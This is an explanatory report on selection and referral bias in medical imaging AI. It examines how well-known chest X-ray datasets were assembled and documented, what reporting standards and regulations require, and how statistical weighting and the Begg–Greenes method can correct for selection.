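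If models do worse for a group because the training data contain few images of it, adding more should help. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that models did best for patients aged 40 to 64 and worse for younger and older patients, who were rarer in the training data. However, CLARiTy did worse for people under 40, who supplied a third of the test images (AUROC 0.749), than for people aged 75 or over, who supplied 2% (AUROC 0.798). The researchers attribute the lower AUROC to diseases being rarer in the young.

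In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested this explanation directly by continuing the training of a partly trained model on 11 datasets of equal size, in which a group's share rose from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. For pleural effusion in MIMIC-CXR, the model did equally well on older patients whether or not this stage of training included any. For skin lesions, it was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if this stage included none from there. Alloula and colleagues propose that a group's share matters when the model already represents that group's images very differently from the rest. In these datasets, that description fits groups defined by scanner or hospital better than groups defined by age. The experiment changed only the last stage of training, so it doesn't show that a model could do without a group's images altogether.

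Small groups in the test data are a separate problem, because chance alone can produce a gap. *Subgroup Validity in Machine Learning for Echocardiogram Data* (2025) had too few non-white patients for any difference by race to be statistically significant. Lotfinia and colleagues shuffled the race labels among patients to remove any real gap, but a test that treated repeated X-rays of one patient as independent still found a significant gap in false positives 52% of the time. Resampling whole patients instead reduced this to 5%.

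Labelling errors are the hardest cause to measure. *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) found that radiologists disagreed at similar rates across patient groups in CheXpert, and concluded that label noise was probably not a major cause of the gaps. But similar rates of disagreement don't rule out errors that radiologists share, such as all overlooking the same disease in the same group. *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (2025) deliberately mislabelled the breast density of one group of women in a set of mammograms. The damage depended on how large the group was and how easily a model could distinguish it from the others. Choosing the threshold on mislabelled images could harm every group if the mislabelled group was a large majority, or if the model could not tell the groups apart.

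## What do the documents of well-known datasets reveal about who is in them?

To judge whether selection explains a model's errors, a developer has to know how patients got into the training data. For a public dataset, this means reading the original paper, the download page and the metadata, which are the facts stored with each image, such as the view or the time. Seven questions cover most of what matters:

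1. Which institution and departments did the scans come from?
2. In which years did staff take them?
3. Who ordered the scans, and why?
4. Which rules determined the scans that the researchers kept?
5. How many scans does each patient have?
6. How did the researchers code a finding that nobody had tested for or mentioned?
7. Whom or what did they remove?

The table gives the answers for the three chest X-ray collections used most often in the studies described so far, and for two small collections from Montgomery County in the United States and Shenzhen in China. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* describes these two as built for tuberculosis screening. Their shared column follows the summary in *MIMIC-CXR, a de-identified publicly available database* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019), so "not stated" in that column means that the summary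 doesn't give the information.

| | NIH-CXR14 | CheXpert | MIMIC-CXR | Montgomery and Shenzhen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institution and setting | NIH research hospital | Stanford Hospital, inpatients and outpatients | Boston hospital, patients X-rayed in the emergency department | Shenzhen hospital; Montgomery setting not stated |
| Years | 1992–2015 | 2002–2017 | 2011–2016 | Not stated |
| Who ordered, and why | Not stated | Reason in many reports since 2024 | Code for the ordering doctor since 2024; reason in some reports | Not stated |
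| Rules for keeping scans | Report matched a disease keyword; frontal views | Radiologist had coded the scan as normal or abnormal | One emergency X-ray, then all the patient's chest X-rays | Not stated; all are PA views |
| Images (per patient) | 112,120 (3.6) | 224,316 (3.4) | 377,110 (5.8) | 138 and 662 (not stated) |
| Unmentioned findings | Absent | Blank | Blank | Not stated |
| Removed | Identifying details | Images with identifying details (sources differ) | Images of other body parts; identifying details | Not stated |

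### What the answers mean for a model

According to an NIH press release (2017), the patients in NIH-CXR14 had volunteered for clinical trials, and many had advanced lung disease. The dataset's paper, *ChestX-ray8* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2017), describes the source of the images only as the institute's archive, so a reader could miss this. Among these patients, an image with no finding may come from someone seriously ill with a disease that doesn't show on a chest X-ray. A model that learns what a normal chest looks like from such images may do worse on healthy people.

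For MIMIC-CXR, Johnson and colleagues listed everyone who had a chest X-ray in the emergency department between 2011 and 2016, then collected all of these patients' chest X-rays from the same years, wherever in the hospital they were taken. Some images are therefore in the dataset only because the patient had an emergency X-ray later. Suppose 1,000 people have a chest X-ray before a planned operation in 2013, and none of them has had one in the emergency department since the start of 2011. If 100 of them have one there by the end of 2016, the dataset contains the 2013 images of only those 100. A model trained on these images to predict who will later have an emergency X-ray will learn that everyone does, although the true rate is 10%.

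CheXpert's main filter was a code that radiologists assigned to X-rays. According to the dataset's datasheet, a structured description published in *Structured dataset documentation* (Garbin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2021), the researchers included only X-rays already coded as normal, a known abnormality or an emergent one. *CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) does not mention this rule in its account of the data collection. The rule's effect depends on when radiologists skipped the code. If they did so mostly on busy nights, the dataset has too few night-time patients.

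Wang and colleagues searched the NIH archive for reports containing any of eight disease terms, yet they labelled 77% of the resulting images as normal, probably because the search also matched phrases such as "no pneumothorax". If so, the normal images come from patients for whom a radiologist thought a disease was worth ruling out, and the search would have missed reports that contained only "clear lungs".

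Labels can also change between versions of a dataset. In the first version of the NIH collection, which had eight disease labels, 6,331 of 108,948 images (5.8%) were labelled as showing fluid around the lungs. In the 14-label version, the figure was 13,317 of 112,120 (11.9%), according to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for NIH Chest X-ray dataset*. The number of patients fell from 32,717 to 30,805. Such a small change in the images could hardly have doubled the number with fluid, so the labelling must have changed as well.

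The card also shows that the test images come from sicker patients than the training images. Pneumothorax appears in 3.0% of the training images and 10.4% of the test images. A model that learned the training rate would underestimate the risk of pneumothorax in the test set, even though all the images come from the same hospital.

The average number of images per patient does not show how unevenly the images are spread. In CheXpert's training set, 35.0% of patients have a single image, while the 5.5% with more than ten images supply 28.8% of the images. Garbin and colleagues warn that this imbalance may reduce the effective size of the dataset.

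How unmentioned findings are coded can have a larger effect than any of these rules. In CheXpert's training images, 6,039 are positive for pneumonia, 2,799 are negative and 18,770 are uncertain. The other 195,806 (87.6%) are left blank because their reports don't mention it. Developers who leave out the uncertain images and the blanks get a pneumonia rate of 68%, while those who leave out only the uncertain images and count the blanks as negative get 3%. The main table in Irvin and colleagues' paper also counts blanks as negative, without a separate column for them, and so shows pneumonia as negative in 89% of examinations, although radiologists explicitly ruled it out in only a small share of these.

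Wang and colleagues discarded uncertain mentions of disease when labelling their dataset. Applying the same rule to CheXpert would remove three quarters of the images whose reports describe pneumonia as present or possible. A developer who trains a model on one dataset and tests it on the other is therefore also testing it against a different definition of pneumonia.

The tuberculosis sets have the opposite problem, because disease is too common in them. Signs of tuberculosis appear on 58 of the 138 Montgomery images (42%) and 336 of the 662 Shenzhen images (51%). If a model trained on the Shenzhen images gave someone a 50% risk in a screening programme where 1% of people had tuberculosis, that person's actual risk would be about 1%. This assumes that the disease looks the same in both groups, which is unlikely if the Shenzhen patients came to hospital with symptoms.

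### What the metadata add

Metadata can correct a wrong description of a dataset's patients. *From Bench to Bedside* (2025) and *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* both describe MIMIC-CXR as images of intensive-care patients. But 66% of the images come from examinations with a PA and a side view, for which patients normally stand, and few people in intensive care can stand. The mistake is understandable, since MIMIC stands for Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care. The official pages also vary in how they describe the patients, and PhysioNet's *The MIMIC-CXR Database* refers to patients admitted to the hospital.

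The download page for *MIMIC-CXR-JPG* (Johnson, Lungren and colleagues, 2024), a converted version of the dataset, lists the view, the time of day, whether the patient was upright or lying down, and a date from which users can calculate the gap between two scans. X-rays of one patient roughly every 24 hours for a week suggest daily checks on a ward. An X-ray at 4 am suggests a worried doctor, as a blood test at that hour did in the study by Agniel and colleagues.

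The share of bedside X-rays can serve as a rough measure of how ill the patients were, but it depends on whether one counts images or examinations. In MIMIC-CXR, 126,292 of the 377,110 images (33%) are portable AP views. The share of examinations done at the bedside is higher, because a standing examination usually produces two images, a front view and a side view, while a bedside examination usually produces one. *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019) lists 123,246 side views. If every standing examination had exactly one side view, 123,246 of the 227,835 examinations were standing, and nearly all the remaining 46% took place at the bedside.

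NIH-CXR14 has only frontal images, so it is best compared with the frontal images in MIMIC-CXR. About 50% of those are portable views, while about 40% of the NIH images that DeGrave and colleagues used were AP views. On this measure, the MIMIC-CXR patients in Boston were somewhat more ill, though some AP images don't come from portable machines.

A few patients with repeated bedside X-rays can account for many of the examinations, so the figure of 46% doesn't mean that nearly half of the patients were too ill to stand. The figure also depends on local habits. One emergency department may keep every patient on a stretcher for the X-ray because it is quicker, while another sends patients to the radiology department if they can walk.

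Other signs of illness may instead suggest that CheXpert's patients, from Stanford, were much sicker than MIMIC-CXR's. Reports mention tubes, pacemakers or other devices in 56% of CheXpert's examinations, compared with 29% in MIMIC-CXR, and there is no finding in 9%, compared with 33%. Some of the difference probably reflects how radiologists write, because the labelling program reads mainly a report's concluding impression, and Stanford's impressions are longer. *CheXpert Plus* (Chambon, Delbrouck and colleagues, 2024) gives their average length as 71 tokens (words or parts of words), while its total for MIMIC-CXR works out at about 42 per impression. A longer impression has more room to mention a pacemaker or an old rib fracture.

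For MIMIC-CXR, researchers can check such guesses against hospital records. *Clinically-aligned Multi-modal Chest X-ray Classification* (2025) reports that 61,856 of the dataset's 65,379 patients also appear in MIMIC-IV-ED, the emergency department part of the Boston database. Those records include vital signs, which measure illness more directly than the choice of X-ray machine does. MIMIC-IV also covers admissions without a chest X-ray, so researchers can study patients who were not referred for one, as Chang and colleagues did when they compared testing rates.

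In July 2024, *MIMIC-CXR Database* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2024) added a code for the doctor who ordered each examination. Researchers can now check whether X-rays ordered by some doctors show disease more often than those ordered by others, though a difference would not by itself reveal the cause.

### What de-identification removes

US privacy law requires hospitals to remove details that could identify a patient before releasing records, and some of these details would also reveal why a patient had a scan. In MIMIC-CXR, Johnson and colleagues shifted each patient's dates by a different random amount into the years 2100 to 2200. This preserves the order of a patient's scans, the gaps between them and the time of day, but removes the real year, season and day of the week. From the X-ray files alone, a researcher therefore can't tell whether a pneumonia model is using the winter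 peak in flu, and can't train the model on earlier years and test it on later ones.

Johnson and colleagues also deleted the part of each report that the hospital's computer had filled in with clinical information from the patient's record. Some reports still include a reason for the scan because the radiologist repeated it. In an example reproduced in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, the patient had Hodgkin's lymphoma and a fever, and the doctor wanted to check for pneumonia. The dataset therefore includes only the reasons that radiologists chose to write down, which they may have done more often in complicated cases.

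Some images still show clues to the reason. When reviewers checked 6,900 MIMIC-CXR images for identifying details, they found text such as "MICU", the abbreviation for a medical intensive care unit. Such text could stay because it doesn't identify anyone. A model can therefore read the ward from the image, but users who look only at the metadata table won't know that the image shows it.

Sources disagree about what happened to CheXpert images with identifying text. The datasheet reports that the researchers excluded them, while Chambon and colleagues write that the original team hid the text. The difference matters if such text was more common on some machines than on others. For example, if an old portable unit printed the patient's name on every film, excluding its images would remove patients too ill to stand, while covering the name would keep them.

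CheXpert was released without the radiologists' reports. CheXpert Plus, an expanded version that Chambon and colleagues published in 2024, includes them. Of its 187,711 reports, 116,231 (62%) have a section on why the doctor ordered the X-ray. Another section with the same purpose appears in 30,865 reports, so at most 78% give a reason. A developer could use these sections to separate patients with a new fever from those having a tube checked.

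Some of the new information needs to be used with care, however. A program replaced the real dates in the reports with invented ones, so gaps calculated from them may be meaningless. The separate field that gives the order of each patient's examinations is more reliable. The insurance field records each patient's status in February 2024. Someone X-rayed at 60 in 2005 would have been 79 by then and probably on public insurance for older people, so the field is a poor guide to how insurance affected access to the scan.

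The image files in CheXpert Plus come with up to 47 technical fields, including the manufacturer and the view but not the date, the hour or the scanner model. *ReXGradient-160K* (2025), a collection from a private company, lists the study date, the institution and the manufacturer for each report. The institution field would let a developer check whether a model does worse at one hospital than at another.

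### Copies and merged versions

Many developers download datasets from sites other than the original, and the documentation may not come with the copy. Each entry in the Hugging Face copy of NIH-CXR14 has an image, a file path and labels, but no age, sex or view. The patient number seems to appear only in the file name. The dataset has an average of 3.6 images per patient, so a developer who splits the images at random will put many patients in both the training and test sets. The dataset card's sections on why the data were collected, their biases and their limitations contain only "[More Information Needed]".

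Hugging Face also hosts a version with patient-level metadata, but its description wrongly attributes the images to routine clinical care, so a user would have no reason to suspect that the patients were trial volunteers. Academic Torrents' *NIH Chest X-ray Dataset of 14 Common Thorax Disease Categories* is safer in this respect because it keeps the original list of metadata fields, including patient number, follow-up number, age, sex and view.

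Copying can also make it hard to see that two datasets contain the same people. According to *Automatic Diagnosis of Pneumothorax from Chest Radiographs* (2020), the SIIM-ACR dataset, in which each pneumothorax is outlined, consists of images from NIH-CXR14, and users have since shared it in another file format on Kaggle, a site for data competitions. A developer who trains a model on NIH-CXR14 and tests it on SIIM-ACR may therefore be testing it on images it was trained on, while believing that the test patients come from another hospital.

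Errors about size spread in a similar way. *Clinically-aligned Multi-modal Chest X-ray Classification* combines MIMIC-CXR with three other datasets, and lists one of them, VinDr-CXR from Vietnam, as having 67,914 images. The dataset's own paper, *VinDr-CXR* (2020), lists 15,000 training scans and 3,000 test scans. The larger number may be a count of annotations, since three people annotated each training scan. Even MIMIC-CXR's own patient counts differ, with 64,588 on its documentation site and 65,379 in its paper. That gap is too small to affect most models, but an error of nearly 50,000 images would lead readers to overestimate the share of training images that came from Vietnamese patients.

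Merging datasets adds a difficulty, because none of the seven questions has a single answer for the combined collection. *In the Picture* (Jiménez-Sánchez, Avlona and colleagues, 2025) warns that merging sources can create shortcuts, as it did when developers combined COVID-19 images with older X-rays of other people. A developer who keeps a source label on every image can at least check whether disease is much more common in one source than in another. If the label is lost, a model may still recognise the source, but nobody can easily test whether it does.

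Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues also point out that what researchers learn about a dataset after its release doesn't reach its users. CheXpert's datasheet appeared two years after the dataset, which doesn't link to it, so a developer who downloads the images may never learn about the filter on radiologists' codes. They propose a "living review", a database that links each dataset to later findings about it, such as corrected labels or newly discovered shortcuts. Their demonstration covers 16 datasets and 24 such findings for chest X-rays and skin lesions. The database depends on researchers to contribute entries and has no way yet to check their accuracy.

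## Do documentation standards ask the right questions, and are they followed?

Documentation standards are meant to ensure that facts such as CheXpert's filter on radiologists' codes are disclosed when a dataset is released. Current standards cover a dataset's origin, its dates and the rules for including scans, but they rarely require creators to state why doctors ordered the scans.

### What dataset makers should disclose

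*Datasheets for Datasets*, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues drafted in 2018 and published in a journal in 2021, introduced the datasheet, a list of questions about why and how a dataset was collected and from whom. The questions apply to any kind of data. If a dataset is a sample from a larger set, its makers should describe the larger set, how they drew the sample and whether the sample is representative. A hospital team could answer that the larger set is the hospital's X-ray archive and that they took every image from 2015 to 2020. That answer is complete, but it leaves out everyone who was never referred for an X-ray.

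STANDING Together is a more specific standard for health data. Alderman, Palmer and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, present its 29 recommendations, 18 of them for people who make datasets and 11 for people who use them. Several of the 18 concern selection:

- Item 1.1d covers the "data origin", meaning the hospital, trial or other setting that generated the data, and how patients get access to care there.
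- Under item 1.1e, makers should explain how they sampled from that origin and the "potential impact on the composition of the dataset".
- Item 1.1f covers changes over time in the patients, in medical practice and in the devices.
- Item 1.3c covers the causes of missing data, especially if they differ between groups.
- Under item 1.3e, makers should identify "areas where exclusion may have been introduced into the data collection process".

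The explanation of item 1.3e comes closest to addressing referral. It gives the example of an ethnic group that has fewer scans than others, with possible causes including barriers to care, differences in practice between hospitals, and risk calculators that use ethnicity. Dataset makers should report such a difference and its likely causes, but none of the 18 items requires them to give the reasons for the scans. The reason a clinician requested a chest X-ray appears only in the glossary, as an example of metadata.

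Suppose two hospitals each publish 10,000 chest X-rays, and both describe them as all adult chest X-rays from a city teaching hospital, 2015 to 2020, with no exclusions. At one hospital, 7,000 of the images come from the wards and 3,000 from GP referrals. At the other, the numbers are reversed. If pneumonia appears on 30% of ward images and 4% of GP images, its prevalence is about 22% in the first dataset and 12% in the second. A developer could see this difference in the labels, but couldn't tell whether it came from the patients, the radiologists or the mix of referrals. A table of how many scans each type of doctor ordered, and why, would help the developer find the cause.

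Alderman and colleagues chose the recommendations by the Delphi method, in which experts vote on a list, see it revised and vote again. The first online round had 194 participants from 25 countries, the second had 106, and the third, on a single item added late, had 71. An item was dropped only if at least 75% voted to exclude it, and none was, so the online votes are weak evidence that every item is necessary. A meeting of 26 people then removed three items and added one. The team also tested the drafts on datasets for COVID-19, mammography and heart failure. These tests can show whether datasets contain the information the recommendations ask for, but not whether developers who have it build better models.

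### What study authors should disclose

Other standards apply to the papers in which researchers describe a model. The table compares them with the two standards for datasets.

| Standard | Who uses it | What it covers about selection | What can still be missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheets for Datasets | Dataset makers | The larger set, the sampling and the period | People who never had a scan |
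| STANDING Together | Dataset makers and users | Origin, sampling, exclusion, missing data | Reasons for the scans |
| TRIPOD+AI | Authors of studies on prediction models | Setting, dates, eligibility, and differences between training and test data | How the patients in both sets differ from the target population |
| CLAIM | Authors of studies on medical imaging AI | Data sources, and how, where and when patients were found | The mix of referrals in an archive |
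| STARD-AI | Authors of studies on diagnostic accuracy | Intended use, and how patients were found | The mix of referrals in an archive |
| PROBAST+AI | Reviewers who judge other people's studies | Data origin, collection and representativeness | Anything the authors left out |

CLAIM and STARD-AI come closest to the right question. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025) presents a minimum set of criteria that extends a 2015 checklist for diagnostic tests of all kinds. Under the 2015 checklist, authors should state how they identified patients, for example by symptoms or earlier test results, and whether they took them consecutively, at random or by convenience. Researchers who recruit people with a cough at a clinic have to say so, but those who work from an archive can answer accurately that they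 searched it for chest X-rays with a report, without explaining why the patients had X-rays.

STARD-AI also covers the model's intended use and its place in the clinical workflow, so readers can compare the intended patients with those in the study. If a company intends its model for everyone who has an ECG but tested it only on people who also had an echocardiogram, readers can see the mismatch even if the authors don't discuss it.

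TRIPOD+AI, a 27-item checklist, requires authors to identify differences between the development and evaluation data in setting, eligibility criteria, outcome and predictors. This would reveal that a model was trained on hospital inpatients but tested on GP patients. It would be less useful for EchoNext, because both sets required an echocardiogram and authors could correctly report no difference on that criterion.

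PROBAST+AI is a tool for judging studies rather than a guide to writing them. *Traditional statistics and artificial intelligence-based prognostic models for predicting type 2 diabetes*, a review that used it, describes 34 questions, 16 on how researchers developed a model and 18 on how they evaluated it. Reviewers can answer "no information", which records the omission, but they can't judge whether the patients were representative if nobody wrote down how they came to be scanned.

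Reporting standards for papers are also limited because many study authors didn't collect their data and can report only what the dataset's makers published. The makers of NIH-CXR14 never published who ordered the X-rays, so someone who downloads it can follow CLAIM conscientiously and still be unable to report this.

### What audits of datasets found

Reinke, Christodoulou and colleagues audited 458 tasks from medical imaging competitions held between 2018 and 2023 (*Medical Imaging AI Competitions Lack Fairness*, 2025). In these competitions, organisers release medical images and rank the models that teams build from them, and researchers often reuse the images for years. Two observers checked each competition independently, and a senior observer settled their disagreements. The paper gives the number of competitions as 249 in one place and 241 in another, but the percentages below refer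 to the 458 tasks.

| Information | Tasks that did not report it |
|---|---|
| Eligibility criteria | 50% |
| How the organisers selected cases | 49% |
| Scanner or other device | 43% |
| Study population | 41% |
| Patients' clinical details, such as diagnosis or treatment | 40% |

For about half the tasks, a developer can't find out the organisers' rules for choosing cases, let alone the doctors' reasons for ordering scans. The other half may not be much clearer, since organisers can state eligibility criteria without describing how patients were referred. The observers may also have missed some information, and 3% of tasks had a website that no longer worked. All the competitions took place before STANDING Together and STARD-AI appeared, so the results don't measure compliance with either.

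The competitions also favour MRI, which appeared in 35% of tasks. Relative to CT and ultrasound, MRI was 4.4 times as common in the competitions as in the scans of older Americans in 2016. For many complaints, patients have an MRI only after a simpler scan, as with the hip fractures described earlier. Competition images may therefore come from patients who have passed through more rounds of selection than most people who are scanned.

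The audit *State of abdominal CT datasets* needs more care because its figures changed between versions. The August 2025 preprint reported a high risk of selection bias in 57% of the 19 datasets with at least 100 cases, out of 46 reviewed, and one doctor rated all 19. The version published in August 2026 used three raters and covered 22 datasets, 15 of which (68%) were at high risk. However, its results section still gives the old 57%, and its discussion states that no dataset had a low risk, although the table lists three.

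Both percentages also measure something narrower than referral. In the published version, "selection bias" means that the patients without the disease are too uniform, for example if none has a condition that resembles it. A dataset can have a low risk of this bias and still contain only patients whom doctors had strong reasons to scan. One collection of scans from 23 centres, made for detecting abdominal injuries, was rated low-risk in all seven categories. Its patients had suffered trauma, so a model trained on it could still do badly on people who come to a clinic with stomach pain.

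For eight of the 22 datasets, the documents contained too little information to rate the period over which hospitals collected the scans. About half of the 47,049 CT studies in the review came from earlier collections, so gaps in one source's documentation can carry over into several later datasets.

Muthu and Shalen (2026), in *VIDS*, scored four well-known datasets against 22 criteria and reported an average of 29%. CheXpert scored lowest, at 20%. The average for "provenance" was 8%, but the five criteria under that heading concern how the images were annotated (the annotator's identity and credentials, the tool, the date and a quality check). None of the 22 criteria covers why a patient was scanned, so a dataset could score 100% without any information about referral.

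The overall scores are not a neutral measure of quality either, because Muthu and Shalen created the standard, all four datasets are older than it, and some of the criteria concern file layout. To demonstrate the standard, they also built a dataset of 100 chest CTs, choosing the scans with the thinnest slices from a collection of 1,010 patients. It passed all 21 automated checks. Radiology staff often choose slice thickness according to what the doctor is looking for, so this rule may have favoured patients with particular complaints. The automated checks don't require dataset makers to describe such a rule, though Muthu and Shalen do so in their paper. They acknowledge that the checks establish only that documentation exists, not that the data are good.

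Audits of published studies show a similar problem with total scores. *Assessment of artificial intelligence (AI) reporting methodology in glioma MRI studies* covered 138 studies of brain tumours from 2018 to 2021. On average, they met 20 of CLAIM's 42 items, and data collection was among the weak areas. Some of the studies predate CLAIM, which appeared in 2020. *Artificial Intelligence for Radiographic Diagnosis of Peri-Implantitis*, a 2026 review of AI for detecting disease around dental implants, found average compliance of 73.3%. Yet none of its studies described the patients in the training and test sets separately, which readers need to spot a spectrum effect. The two reviews cover different fields and had different assessors, so the higher figure is not evidence that reporting has improved.

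### What the law requires

Alderman and colleagues leave it to funders and regulators to decide whether to make STANDING Together compulsory. The University of Birmingham's *New Recommendations to Increase Transparency and Tackle Potential Bias in Medical AI* reports that the UK Medical Research Council and the British and Australian medicines regulators have included it in their guidance. This gives the recommendations some weight but does not make them legally binding.

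The European Union's AI Act does create legal duties. Muthu and Shalen summarise its Article 10 as requiring data governance, data quality, representativeness and bias control in high-risk AI systems, which include many medical devices. The article also covers where the data came from and how the provider collected them. It refers specifically to the people on whom the system is meant to be used, and comparing the data with that population is the right way to detect selection bias. A company that sells a model for people who were never referred should therefore have to explain why data from referred patients are good enough.

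The duty falls on the company that sells the system, not on a hospital that publishes images for research. Much of the evidence goes into technical files for regulators, so outside researchers may never see it. As passed in 2024, the Act would apply these rules to medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this to August 2028 at the latest. On either timetable, as of December 2026, device makers don't yet have to comply.

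The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices recommended that companies describe how they collected their data and how well the data represent the intended patients. FDA guidance is not legally binding, but companies seeking clearance have good reason to follow it. Even a published summary can leave unclear how patients came to be included in the data, as with the contradictory descriptions of EchoNext's validation study.

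### Is more documentation worth the effort?

The best argument for documentation is that some facts about selection are known only to the people who made the dataset. A user can count the bedside X-rays or look for repeated patients, but nobody could have worked out CheXpert's filter on radiologists' codes from the images alone. A hospital can record such facts with little effort at the start, but may be unable to reconstruct them ten years later if staff have left or it has replaced its computer systems.

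The work needed to follow a standard depends on what it requires. In *Toward AI-Ready Medical Imaging Data*, Nikolov, Amorim and colleagues (2025) say that research teams can take months to set up the systems that prepare medical images for reuse. They also warn that X-ray files often record the wrong view or side of the body, so someone may have to check them by hand. Adding a field for the reason for the scan would not help much if clinicians filled it in carelessly.

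However, makers can classify a random sample of scans instead of all of them. If reading one request takes ten seconds, 200,000 requests take about 556 hours, but 1,000 take less than three. If 30% of the requests in the sample mention a suspected infection, the true share is probably between 27% and 33%. That is precise enough to distinguish a dataset of emergency patients from one of routine checks, but a model that uses the reason for each scan would need every scan classified.

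Privacy is a more serious obstacle to publishing individual records. Scan requests can contain names, dates and rare diagnoses, and Nikolov and colleagues note that software can reconstruct a face from some head scans. Publishing totals avoids most of this risk. STANDING Together allows dataset makers to publish personal attributes as totals when individual records could identify someone. Makers could publish the reasons for scans the same way, combining categories with very few patients.

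Critics can also object that people fill in longer forms with less thought. *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists, Items, Guidelines*, a review, warns that STARD-AI's length may discourage people from using it. Alderman and colleagues intend their recommendations to prompt inquiry, not to serve as a checklist. The competition audit gives reason to doubt that paperwork guides behaviour. Only 40% of competitions with peer-reviewed plans used the data licence that the conference chairs had approved, even though a licence is much easier to check than a claim that the patients are representative.

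There is little evidence that documentation changes what developers do. *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence to Predict and Manage Complications in Patients With Multimorbidity* refers to studies in which following the original STARD checklist led to better reporting. Better reporting is useful, but it is what such a checklist directly produces, and it doesn't show that researchers chose more suitable patients or that readers avoided unsuitable datasets.

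Researchers could test this by giving two groups of developers the same images and task, but only one group a table of who ordered the scans and why. They could then compare which images each group used and how well the resulting models worked on people who had never been referred. If the models were equally good, the table would still help doctors and regulators judge where a model is safe to use, but it would not have made the model better.

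## Can selection be corrected after the data are collected?

A developer who knows how patients got into a dataset can try to correct for selection bias statistically. All such methods use patients who had a scan or a definitive test to estimate something about people who did not, and they differ mainly in what the analyst assumes about those people. The only way to avoid these assumptions is to test some of them.

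### Weighting the patients in the dataset

If doctors scan one in ten people of a certain kind, an analyst can count each of those patients ten times, so that they also stand for the nine who had no scan. To see when this works, let x be what doctors record about a person before any scan, such as age, smoking and symptoms. It can't include the image, because people without a scan have none. As before, S equals 1 for people in the dataset. Bayes' rule gives the share of the dataset that each kind of person makes up:

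P(x | S=1) = P(x) × P(S=1 | x) / P(S=1)

Solving for P(x) gives their share of the target population:

P(x) = P(x | S=1) × P(S=1) / P(S=1 | x)

The analyst can therefore recover the mixture of people in the target population by weighting each patient by P(S=1) / P(S=1 | x). Since P(S=1) is the same for everyone, the weights are proportional to 1 / P(S=1 | x). The weighted average of a model's errors then equals its average error in the target population, if people with the same x have the same average error whether or not doctors scanned them.

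Suppose the target population has 100 smokers, half of whom have a chest X-ray, and 900 non-smokers, a tenth of whom do. The archive holds 50 smokers, 20 with lung disease, and 90 non-smokers, 9 with lung disease, so its prevalence is 21%. Weighting each smoker by 2 and each non-smoker by 10 gives 40 + 90 = 130 ill people out of 1,000, or 13%. A developer can use the same weights in training, so that a mistake on a non-smoker counts five times as much as one on a smoker.

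Weighting fails for people who have no chance of a scan. If a hospital never X-rays healthy people under 30, their weight would be one divided by zero, and the archive has no images to apply it to. Weighting is nearly as unreliable when the chance is very small. A patient with a 1 in 500 chance of a scan counts as 500 people, so one wrong label can change the estimate a lot. Chang and Wiens point out that such extremes are likely in medicine, because doctors often test everyone who has certain symptoms and almost nobody else.

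Analysts often cap the weights. Balachandar and colleagues treated any chance of testing below 5% as 5%, so no woman in their weighted comparison counted more than 20 times. A cap makes the estimate steadier but leaves some of the bias. Analysts can also estimate something different. For studies of treatment effects, *A tutorial for propensity score weighting methods* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives guidance on choosing what to estimate when the usual averages are out of reach for this reason. A developer in the same position could report a model's accuracy only for people over 30.

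A more common problem is that the doctor noticed something the record lacks. In an earlier example, 1,000 people had identical records, 100 were ill, and doctors tested 300, including 80 of the ill. Based on the records, everyone had a 30% chance of a test, so every tested patient gets the same weight and the estimated risk stays at 27% instead of the true 10%. The right weights would be 1.25 for each tested patient who was ill and about 4.1 for each who was healthy, but an analyst could calculate them only by already knowing how many of the untested people were ill. In Balachandar's mammogram data, weighting likewise failed to correct the false impression that breast cancer risk eventually falls with age.

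A developer who can't observe every cause of selection may still be able to estimate how badly a model could do. Liu, Wang and Altman (2026), in *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models*, assume the developer has full data from the target population on some causes, such as age and income, and only averages and variances for the rest. They weight patients by the known causes and multiply each patient's error by a second factor that allows for the worst case. Suppose diabetic 60-year-olds with heart disease make up 3% of a hospital's patients at a given income, but 5% of its disabled patients at that income. Their errors then count 5/3 times as much, as if everyone in the target population were disabled.

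The researchers tested the method on 255,612 participants in All of Us by imposing their own selection rules, so they knew the true error. The true error fell within their upper limit in 97% of the prediction tasks. Ordinary weights based on the known causes gave overly optimistic estimates in 18%. But the ordinary weights were off by only 0.01 on average in log loss, a measure of error, while the upper limit was too high by 0.06, so a developer who relies on it may reject some acceptable models. The upper limit can also be too low if the dataset is small or selection is severe. It requires the dataset to contain every cause of selection, so it also fails when selection depends on a doctor's unrecorded impression. The method was designed mainly for tables of simple categories, and it estimates a model's error without reducing it.

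### Correcting for missing definitive tests

Verification bias is easier to correct, because everyone in the study has the result of the first test and only the definitive result is missing for some. According to *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy*, one review found this bias in 31 of 33 studies of tests for coronary artery disease. Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published the standard correction in 1983.

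Suppose an AI model reads the scans of 1,000 people, and doctors order the definitive test for most of those with a positive result but few of the others.

| | Positive result | Negative result |
|---|---|---|
| People | 200 | 800 |
| Had the definitive test | 160 | 80 |
| Ill, among those who had it | 120 (75%) | 4 (5%) |
| Estimated ill in the whole group | 150 | 40 |
| Estimated healthy in the whole group | 50 | 760 |

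Among the 240 people with a definitive result, the model's sensitivity is 120 out of 124, or 96.8%, and its specificity is 76 out of 116, or 65.5%. The Begg–Greenes correction applies the 75% disease rate to everyone with a positive model result and the 5% rate to everyone with a negative one, as in the last two rows. Sensitivity falls to 150 out of 190, or 78.9%, and specificity rises to 760 out of 810, or 93.8%. This is a form of weighting, in which each verified person with a positive model result counts as 1.25 people and each verified person with a negative one counts as ten.

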